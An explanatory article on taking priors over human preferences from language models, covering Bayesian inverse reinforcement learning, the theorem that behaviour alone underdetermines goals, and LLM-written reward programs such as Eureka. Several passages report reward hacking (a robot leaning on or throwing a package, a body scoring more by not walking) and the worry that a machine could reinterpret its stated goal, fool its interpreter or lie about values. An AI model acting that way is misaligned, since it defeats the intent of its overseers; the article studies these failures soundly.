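# Pretrained Language Models as Priors over Human Preferences and Rewards

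## What it means to have a prior over what a person wants

A prior over human preferences is a set of probabilities that a machine assigns to different accounts of what a person wants, before it has any evidence from that person. A household robot or a travel assistant needs one because people seldom say everything they want, and the machine has to act anyway. Engineers usually wrote the prior by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also taken it from pretrained language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn a good deal about how people live and what they tend to like by training on very large amounts of human text.

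The idea of leaving a machine's goal open is older than pretrained language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how well they serve what someone wants, and the machine learns by trial and error to score as high as it can. Designers get such rules wrong even in simple cases. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the single goal with "a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution" over them, as quoted in *Value learning*, a page on the forum LessWrong.

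### Bayes' rule for rewards

A machine of this kind is a Bayesian value learner. Each candidate answer to the question of what the person wants is a reward hypothesis, R, which may take the form of a reward function or of a goal in words. All the hypotheses that the machine considers make up its hypothesis set, and the prior P(R) gives each of them a probability. The machine then watches the person do something, or hears an answer. For every R it works out the likelihood, P(behaviour | R), which is how probable that behaviour would be if R were what the person wanted. Bayes' rule combines the two:

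P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means that the machine multiplies the two numbers for each hypothesis and then rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation. To choose an action, the machine scores each available action under every hypothesis and averages the scores, weighted by the posterior probabilities. This average is the action's expected reward, and the machine takes the action with the highest one.

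*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of this problem using flight recommendations. A simulated traveller gives departure time, duration, stops and price each a positive or negative weight, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. An ideal assistant sees five such choices and updates its probabilities for the traveller's weights after each. The paper distinguishes between the assistant's beliefs about the traveller, the rule that turns those beliefs into a choice, and the flight it recommends. Different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation, so a system that recommends well need not have a good estimate of what the traveller wants.

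When the evidence is behaviour, the problem has the name inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the single answer with a probability distribution. They also dropped the assumption that the person never errs. Let Q*(s, a, R) be the total reward a person could expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, if R were the true reward function. Their likelihood is

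P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

where α expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. At α = 0 every action is equally probable and behaviour carries no information about goals. With a very large α the person almost always takes the best action, and a single choice can all but eliminate a hypothesis. This formula is an assumption about people, and the posterior is only as good as that assumption. According to *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, a forum post, a prior over preferences is of little use until someone has also settled the rule for updating it.

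A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that loses the least reward on average over the posterior is the best policy for the posterior's average reward function, so the machine can average first and plan once. Averages do hide bad cases, though, and in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the learner can either maximise expected reward or follow a risk-averse criterion that gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

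Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that this rules out teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor instructor, because an instructor would stop to show where the spare beans are. In their formal model, now known as an assistance game, the person and the robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward. Both know the prior over reward functions, but only the person knows the actual one, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask. There is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot relies only on the current state of the world and its current probabilities over reward functions.

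One of their examples shows how much a robot's choice can depend on those probabilities. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If the robot's average estimate of θ is one half, making 90 of either item has an expected reward of 45 and making 50 of each has an expected reward of 50, so it makes 50 of each. If the estimate is above 5/9, it makes only paperclips. When the robot has no evidence from the person, it makes this decision using only its prior.

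### The desk

A smaller example, with invented numbers, can be checked by hand. Someone tells a robot to tidy a desk that has loose papers and dirty dishes on it. A designer has listed two things the person might mean, throwing the papers away and filing them, and given each a probability of 0.5. This is a designer-listed set, meaning that the system's builders wrote it out in advance. When the robot consults a language model, the model generates the same two hypotheses and a third, that the person may want the papers left alone and only the dishes cleared. It gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

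Before the robot touches anything, the person picks up a paper, looks at it and puts it back where it was. Someone who wants the papers left alone would do this much more often than someone who wants them gone.

| What the person wants | Likelihood of putting the paper back | Designer's prior | Designer's posterior | Model's prior | Model's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: throw loose papers away | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
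| B: file them | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| C: leave them, clear only the dishes | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.44 |

With the model's prior, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives the last column, up to rounding. Leaving the papers alone started as the least probable hypothesis and is now the most probable.

The designer's robot now gives an 80 per cent probability that the person wants filing. If the person puts a second paper back, that rises to 94 per cent, even though people who want filing put a paper back only one time in five. The designer's prior gives zero probability to the person wanting the papers left alone, and zero times any likelihood is zero, so no evidence can raise that probability. With the model's prior, the second paper raises it to 78 per cent.

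A robot that maximizes its expected score may act against the most probable hypothesis about what a person wants. Suppose an action scores 1 if the person wanted it and 0 if not, except that filing scores 0.5 if the person wanted the papers thrown away, because it still clears the desk. After one returned paper, the robot with the model's prior expects about 0.47 from filing the papers and 0.44 from leaving them alone, so it files them, even though the person most probably wants them left alone. After two returned papers, the expected scores are about 0.20 and 0.78, so it leaves them alone.

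### What is on the list, and how much each item weighs

A prior over what a person wants can leave out the correct hypothesis or assign it the wrong probability. Evidence corrects a wrong probability if the robot gets enough of it before acting, but it cannot add a hypothesis that the prior left out.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a household example of a missing hypothesis. A person pushes a robot arm downwards because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The designer's set contains nothing about distance from the table, so the robot treats the push as evidence for a different wish on its list. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this error, because the probabilities only compare the listed hypotheses with one another and don't show whether any of them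 is right. In the paper, the robot estimates the person's reliability (the α above, written there as β) together with the goal. If the person looks nearly random even under the best hypothesis, the robot concludes that its list is probably inadequate and can give the push less influence.

They acknowledge that this check becomes less reliable as the hypothesis set grows richer. Some wrong hypothesis can then more easily explain a given push tolerably well, so the robot mistakes a missing goal for a little noise. This matters for language models because their appeal is that they add hypotheses. A larger set should omit the person's actual goal less often, but when it does omit it, the robot will have a harder time noticing.

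A prior can do damage even when it includes the right goal, if it gives that goal too little probability. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fisac (2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At a certain point, the shape the person wants has only one good next move, a block on the side. The other shape has two equally good moves, a block on the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is a near-perfect solo builder therefore treats a side block as twice as probable under the true goal as under the wrong one. If the robot began with a probability of 0.7 on the wrong shape, the side block only raises the probability of the true goal from 0.3 to 0.46, and the robot's next block completes the wrong shape. Whenever its prior on the wrong shape exceeds 2/3, the person has no move that prevents this. *Corrigible Assistance in One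 Round* solves the problem by changing the likelihood. Its robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it, and the same side block is then enough to identify the right shape.

Good prior weights make learning more accurate. Ramachandran and Amir showed this with simple adventure games, in which a character searches a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. They filled the dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base and compared several priors. One prior encoded the knowledge that similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked stops mattering once the character has the treasure. This prior recovered the true rewards significantly better than priors without such knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir ended by asking whether background knowledge could yield more informative priors for particular problems, and a language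 model is an obvious place to look for it.

Whether its weights deserve trust depends partly on whether they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the things they describe turn out to be true. If a calibrated source gives many claims a probability of 0.6, about 60 per cent of them are true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, defines calibration similarly. One desk is not enough to tell whether 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are calibrated; that takes many desks with many owners. Suppose that of a hundred owners, 60 want the papers thrown away, 30 want them filed and 10 want them left alone. The model's probabilities are then perfectly calibrated, but they don't help distinguish one owner from another because they are the same for everyone. The designer's list is worse for these owners, since it gives zero probability to something that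 ten of them want.

### Where a language model can enter

A language model can supply nearly any part of this scheme, and some systems use one for several parts. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) note that researchers often have to write out the hypothesis set by hand. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes, can weight them, and estimates the probability of each of the diner's moves under each hypothesis. The system then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic outside the model.

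In a test by Gelpí and colleagues, a simulated diner leaves an open Chinese restaurant behind, walks towards a Japanese one, finds it closed and turns back to eat Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that the diner likes Japanese food best and Chinese food next. The combined system gave that hypothesis 48.4 per cent of the posterior, while GPT-4o, judging the same 20 hypotheses directly, gave it 1.2 per cent. These runs began with equal weights on all the hypotheses, so the improvement came from the likelihoods and the arithmetic, and it doesn't show how good the weights assigned by the model itself would be. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a model trained on human text may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which later inference could entrench.

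Researchers have obtained likelihoods from language models in several ways. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a person's situation in a prompt and has the model answer A for "likely" or B for "unlikely". In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model generates plausible actions for each candidate goal, and the robot compares them with what the person did. GOOD, a dialogue system that *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses for comparison, has a language model play the user under each candidate goal. It also adds and discards candidate goals during the conversation.

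A model can also choose which questions to ask. A question is useful if the likelihoods of its answers differ between hypotheses. In Lazarski and Fisac's block game, the robot learns nothing from the person's first block, because both shapes begin with it. Asking the desk's owner whether they like tidiness would be equally uninformative, but asking whether the papers may be moved would distinguish the hypothesis that the owner wants them left alone from the other two.

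The remaining route, training a reward model, involves no explicit list. Developers train a language model further on human comparisons until it outputs a score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, because nobody can write down a rule for helpfulness and developers must learn one from human data. The reward model starts with the parameters of a pretrained language model, and whatever those parameters already favour acts as a prior, though no one stated it as probabilities.

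A reward function written by a language model can play a similar role when an algorithm learns a correction to it from human preferences. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a failure on a simulated walking task. The language model chose the right terms (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them so that the simulated body earned more reward by not walking. The learning algorithm had to cancel this effect before it could make progress. On Meta-World, a separate collection of robot tasks, the language model's reward was the best of the three starting points compared.

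All of these are priors over rewards, meaning over what is worth achieving. A prior over actions is a guess about which moves are sensible when the task already supplies the reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) takes a prior over actions from a language model.

### How training shapes the guess

The model's guess depends on its training, which has two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model's guess about a messy desk roughly follows what people write about messy desks. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and then, commonly, on human feedback. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns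 to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Its guess about the desk now also reflects what the raters approved of.

Post-training tends to damage calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that training on instructions and human feedback makes their calibration worse even where it makes their answers more accurate. *BaseCal* (2026) also links post-training to systematic overconfidence, and charts calibration on trivia questions across the training stages of Olmo2, an open model. Reward models are one suspected cause, because they often score confident answers higher whether or not the answers are correct, according to work summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Most benchmarks also encourage confident answers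 by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

These measurements mostly concern questions with a known right answer, and good calibration on trivia does not guarantee good calibration about people. Calibration can also depend on how a prior is elicited, meaning how a researcher asks an expert or a language model for it. A researcher can elicit a prior from a language model in at least two ways, by reading off the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or by having it state a probability in words. For post-trained models, the stated probabilities can be better calibrated, though they also tend to be too high.

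Overconfidence would change what the robot does at the desk. Suppose the language model had ranked the three hypotheses in the same order but given them probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. After the person puts the first paper back, the probability that they want the papers thrown away would still be 0.76, so the robot would reach for the bin.

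## Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals, and what text may add

The robot at the desk learned from a returned paper only because it already had likelihoods, which rest on an assumption about how people turn wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, behaviour never determines a single reward function. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

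### Many goals behind one behaviour

The proof splits a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is whatever turns those wants into action, including the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. Together they produce the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and reward function compatible with the person if p(R) = π. They make the machine's task as easy as they can by assuming it already has the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do.

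Every reward function R is still compatible with what the machine knows, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces the person's policy π. That pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. Three pairs of planner and reward function show how much can depend on the choice of pair. All three predict that the person at the desk puts the paper back.

| Reward function | Planner | What a helpful robot would do |
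|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest score | Exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest score | Anything except what the person would have done |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward function and follows the policy | Anything, because the person wants nothing |

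In the language of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a policy under a given reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The likelihood is a sum over all planners, so it can't be computed without P(p), a prior over planners. Ramachandran and Amir's formula supplies this prior by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. But real errors are often systematic. Suppose the desk's owner has meant to file the papers every week for six months and has never done it. A robot that expects only random errors will conclude that the owner likes the pile.

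Watching the owner for longer doesn't help if two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Bayes' rule then multiplies both priors by the same likelihood, so their ratio never changes. If a robot's prior favours "wants the papers kept" over "wants them gone but always does the opposite of what would achieve that" by 99 to 1, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million observations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, notes that this does no harm when the hypotheses are scientific theories, since either can be used to make predictions. But a robot has to act on a reward function, and opposite reward functions call for opposite actions.

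A robot that learns a person's goals from behaviour alone could incur large regret, which is the reward lost by not acting in the best way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. The person's behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

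Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Running the planner in a compatible pair on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

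A sensible account of a person must also state how strong each bias is and where it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. They cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

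This half of the case is weaker than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, supporting this with qualitative arguments, and the results about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But even if the conjecture were false, the sensible account would only be as simple as the absurd ones, not simpler. Negating both the planner and the reward function would also still leave the behaviour unchanged and add almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't separate what a person wants from its exact opposite.

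### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless routinely infer one another's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong's forum post *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. One example is the assumption that if someone says "I shouldn't have done that", the action was probably a mistake.

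The post uses three versions of anchoring to show how much such assumptions matter. In the usual experiment, a random number shifts the price that people offer. In the second version, the seller insults or compliments them first. In the third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast. Even if the price moved by the same amount each time, Armstrong would call the first shift a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. These labels depend on what people think should matter to a buyer, and he adds that different people and cultures would judge the cases very differently.

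Information from inside a person's head could help too. In an example from the theorem paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the observer knew what the program's variables stood for. Watching Alice play other hands would also reveal her goal in practice, but according to the paper, an observer who does this already relies on many normative assumptions.

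### Kasparov and the daughter

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that the theorem mattered much in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

In *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, Armstrong (2023) agreed that Kasparov was not trying to lose, but described chess games in which he himself was. He played against his young daughter and tried to lose, without making it obvious, to give her confidence. Sometimes he won anyway because she missed the trick he had left open for her. An observer who saw only the moves would have seen a player make some weak moves and win. The context, including $700,000 in prize money, makes it absurd to think that Kasparov was trying to lose. But drawing that conclusion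 from the prize money requires knowing that people value real dollars more than Monopoly dollars, though both are coloured paper.

Russell's objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that the theorem matters in practice mainly when a robot lacks the right normative assumptions. A robot that has them is unlikely to conclude that Kasparov wanted to lose. Armstrong proposed that a language model could supply these assumptions, because human text is full of them, both stated and implied.

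Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He described Kasparov moving his queen to a slightly worse square than he could have, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess. Armstrong also reported sensible answers to a few other examples.

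The test is limited because the daughter version states that Kasparov was trying to encourage her to play, which gives away part of the answer. Armstrong also judged which answers were right by his own sense of what was obvious. A stronger model could handle far subtler stories, but success would still mean agreeing with human readers about what the character wanted.

Armstrong added two caveats. A model that works on text must use words with the same meanings people do, and it must extend words such as "flourishing" sensibly to situations nobody has yet described. One commenter thought that capable models would manage both, because language already reflects the world so closely. Armstrong replied that a machine pursuing a goal stated in words has an incentive to shift the words towards meanings that are easier to satisfy. The commenter answered that this happens only if the same machine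 also controls how the goal is interpreted. Armstrong thought that even if the two were separated, the machine could try to fool the interpreter.

### What the model adds to the proof

Armstrong concluded that, with those caveats, language models overcome the problem of learning goals from behaviour, though he also wrote that the theorem remains true. A language model supplies a prior over pairs of planners and reward functions, which behaviour alone does not, but it can't show that this prior is correct.

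One model might assume that people who leave papers lying for six months are putting off a chore, and another that they like having everything in view. Both predict that the pile of papers will still be there next week, so a robot could watch the desk indefinitely without learning which is correct. It could ask the owner, but an answer is also behaviour, and treating it as sincere and well informed is another normative assumption. *Normative assumptions* considers training a machine on a database of statements labelled as lies or half-truths, but objects that the labels are only more human answers.

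For a household robot, researchers can still usefully check whether a model's assumptions match those of the owner, or of most people. A designer would need to write separate rules for championship chess, chess with a child and countless other situations, whereas a model's training text covers most of them. But the model's assumptions are spread across billions of parameters, which makes them harder to inspect than a designer's formula.

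It is also unclear whose assumptions the model supplies. A commenter on Armstrong's post repeated his questions with two OpenAI models. Text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, gave the same sensible answers, while the original davinci produced varied and unhelpful text. Davinci may have absorbed the same assumptions but not treated the prompt as a question to answer. The feedback at least affected which assumptions appeared in the answers, and the commenter noted that OpenAI could have collected it from different people with different instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that these people's judgements might play: extending the designers' own judgement, providing independent evidence about moral or social facts, or carrying authority. If they only extend the designers' judgement, a prior from the trained model is partly the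 designers' prior again, in a form that is harder to read.

Armstrong had asked GPT-3 to infer goals from behaviour. Another commenter, who called the theorem paper "our paper", suggested having the model predict behaviour from goals instead. The commenter pointed out that text explicitly inferring goals from behaviour is rare and often wrong, because goals are hard to put into words, whereas people describe behaviour easily and often. A system could give the model a goal, have it predict what a person with that goal would do, and search for goals whose predictions match the observed behaviour. This uses the model to estimate the likelihood of behaviour given a goal, and Bayes' rule to infer the goal, as several later systems do. The commenter also warned that the goal must be in words for the model and in numbers for the algorithm that later maximises it, and that a person's true reward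 function may be too complex to resemble anything in the training text.

Inverting the model makes better use of its training text, but the theorem still applies. When a model predicts what someone who wants a tidy desk will do, its prediction already includes an assumption about how often such people procrastinate, so the likelihood now contains the prior over planners. More varied behaviour can narrow down the remaining goals, as the commenter hoped, but only among goals for which the model predicts different behaviour.

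### Understanding values and caring about them

If a language model has absorbed so much about what people want, specifying a machine's goals should be easier than it once looked. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) put this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for arguing that advanced AI will be very hard to align with human values. Yudkowsky had once illustrated the difficulty of specifying goals with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out of it, because the wish left out almost everything the person cared about.

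Barnett's claim was about an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He said that MIRI never expected advanced machines to misunderstand people. But a machine might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't provide such a function. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers when asked which outcomes were good, and Barnett expected that developers could soon use a successor's answers as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

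The MIRI researchers replied that this had never been the hard part. Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human approval easily, and that shaping what a machine prefers is a different, harder problem. Bensinger quoted an argument about contraception from Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, that people can understand what evolution "designed" sex for without feeling any duty to reproduce. Bensinger also asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about values when a machine could already consult a person.

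A reader of Barnett's post answered that question well by pointing out that a person on the telephone lacks the context of the decision, can't take in all of it and is too slow to consult about every step. A language model built into the system has none of these limits. This matters for a robot that must compare thousands of possible outcomes before it moves, and it is a strong practical reason to take a prior from a model.

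Another reply in the same discussion is similar to the theorem's result about simplicity. As a machine's model of the world improves, human values become easier to specify within it, but so do all the goals nobody wants it to have. The outcome depends on how easily training reaches the right goal compared with the wrong ones, and a better model of the world does not necessarily change that.

Barnett's side of the argument about specification is stronger for systems in which a language model guesses what people want and a separate planner acts on that guess. The designers can connect the guess to the planner themselves, so the language model doesn't need to care about the outcome. But the guess must remain sound when the planner searches hard for a high score. Bensinger recalled Yudkowsky's example of programmers who build a machine to produce smiles. While the machine is weak, it makes people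 happy, but once it can consider more options, it proposes injecting them with heroin. A score that matches ordinary judgement on familiar outcomes can fail in the same way, because a planner that searches widely enough will reach outcomes unlike any that people have described.

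## Language models that write reward functions

The most direct way to train an agent on a language model's estimate of what someone wants is to use the model's answers as the reward. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) did this with GPT-3. A small program turned the agent's behaviour into text. GPT-3 received that text along with a description of the task, the user's account of what they wanted, and the question of whether the behaviour fitted that account. Another small program turned the answer into a 1 or a 0, which the agent received as its reward.

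"Reward Design with Language Models" tested GPT-3 as a reward function on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The agent had to refuse the offers that a particular user would refuse, such as anything below 30 per cent of the money. GPT-3 was given ten labelled examples, or one example with a short explanation, but never the rule itself. In the matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, and their combined choices determine what each receives. GPT-3 was given no examples, only a named objective, such as equality or the greatest total welfare. In DealOrNoDeal, the agent bargained over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as stubborn or versatile, which GPT-3 had to infer from three explained examples.

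The baseline was a small model trained on the same examples for the two tasks with examples, and GPT-3 without the objective for the matrix games. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of the rewards and of the agents that learned from them.

| Task | Rewards: baseline | Rewards: GPT-3 | Agent: baseline | Agent: GPT-3 | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67 | 91 | 67 | 90 | 100 |
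| Matrix games | 19 | 61 | 54 | 88 | 100 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50 | 90 | 33 | 80 | 84 |

In the bargaining task, the small model needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as GPT-3 did with three. GPT-3's advantage came partly from the explanations. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from the single Ultimatum Game example, labelling accuracy dropped by about 32 per cent on average. Memory may also have contributed, because accuracy in the matrix games mostly fell when the researchers shuffled the familiar payoffs.

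In a pilot study, ten people each chose a bargaining style and labelled three example negotiations. They rated the resulting agent 3.7 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the reverse of their labels. The reversed-label agent is a weak baseline, but the study involved real users whose objectives nobody had written down as a rule.

The agent's reward did not reflect GPT-3's uncertainty. An answer only slightly more probable than the alternative and one that was nearly certain both became a 1. Kwon and colleagues suggested using the probabilities the model assigns to its words as a graded reward, but left this for later work.

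### Eureka

Asking a language model about every attempt is expensive when a simulated robot practises for millions of steps. The model can instead write the reward function once, as a computer program that runs without it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, combined this with a search over many such programs:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what a program can measure, such as the position of a fingertip. The researchers leave out any existing reward code.
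2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
4. A separate task score grades the policies, and the system keeps the program whose policy scores highest.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning program along with statistics showing how the task score and each term of the reward changed during training. It also gets general advice, for example to rescale or discard a term that never changes. It then writes 16 new versions.

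Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times for each task. When they gave GPT-4 only the task score, without the training statistics, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. It reports that Eureka did better on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The human rewards had an advantage because engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for them. Eureka had the advantage of being able to choose among up to 400 programs per task, using the same score that later decided the comparison.

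The benchmarks' developers had written that score too. For a humanoid told to run as fast as possible, the score is its forward speed. For two robot hands told to open a pair of scissors, it is 1 once the joint has passed a set angle and 0 otherwise. So people had already decided what counted as success before GPT-4 wrote anything. That left GPT-4 with reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards that guide the learner toward success. Hands that move at random almost never open the scissors, so the learner needs rewards along the way, such as one for getting closer to the handles. Eureka's result shows that GPT-4 with a search can write better training signals than experts, but not that it is better than experts at guessing what people want.

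The programs fit this reading. Most were only weakly correlated with the human rewards, and a few were negatively correlated yet trained much better policies. These correlations would be alarming if the programs were competing descriptions of the goal, but they are harmless if the programs are different ways of training policies to reach the same goal.

GPT-4's unaided guesses in the first round performed worse on average than the designers' rewards, and overtook them only as the search went on. Starting the search from a human reward gave better results than either source alone on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. The language model also combined quantities poorly in the walking task from *Residual Reward Models*. Eureka can recover from such a mistake because it shows up in the task score.

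Eureka's free-form reward programs also did better than rewards built from a list of permitted terms. In an earlier system, Language to Rewards, a language model fills in a template and sets the parameters of reward terms that people have written. Ma and colleagues built those terms from components of the human-written reward functions where they could, but the system still did much worse than Eureka on the more complicated tasks.

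### The search since Eureka

Eureka keeps only the best program from each round, so a poor program that wins an early round can misdirect the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the programs in a tree. It explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing software, which divides effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has hardly tried. The language model extends a branch by changing terms or weights, borrowing parts from high-scoring programs, reviewing the branch's history, or deliberately trying something different.

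Gao and colleagues used a scale on which training on the bare task score gives 0 and training on the human-designed reward gives 1. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 over seven tasks and Eureka averaged 2.00. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, RF-Agent scored 1.70, but Eureka scored 0.63 and no longer beat the human-designed reward.

RF-Agent also has the language model rate how likely each program is to produce an expert-level policy. This rating is closer to a stated prior than anything in Eureka, but it is a guess about which programs will train a policy well. RF-Agent reduces the rating's weight as the search goes on.

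Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, changed how reward programs are evaluated. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5, which can also interpret images. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, reviews recordings of each trained robot, and gives every subtask a score between 0 and 1 with a written reason. RDA selects the program with the highest average score and uses the written reasons to guide the next revision.

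One instruction was for a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Early in the search, the robot got the package to the target every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso. In response to the weak hand contact, GPT-5 rewrote the reward so that moving the package counted only while both hands touched it. A robot trained with Eureka on the same instruction threw the package.

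On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards, but it completed slightly fewer tasks than Eureka. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores after rating videos of the robots. If the two models miss the same faults, the scores are too high.

Each of these systems came with its own tests, so their claims are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reimplemented 14 methods in one framework and compared six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and all but one of the methods had nearly the same training budget. REvolve, which keeps several populations of programs and recombines them, did best overall. None of the others consistently beat the rest, so the study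 did not reproduce RF-Agent's clear lead over Eureka.

The study also switched 30 design choices on and off. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple, such as summarising the feedback or letting the model see its last four attempts. Some of the progress reported since Eureka may therefore depend on the tasks and models used to measure it.

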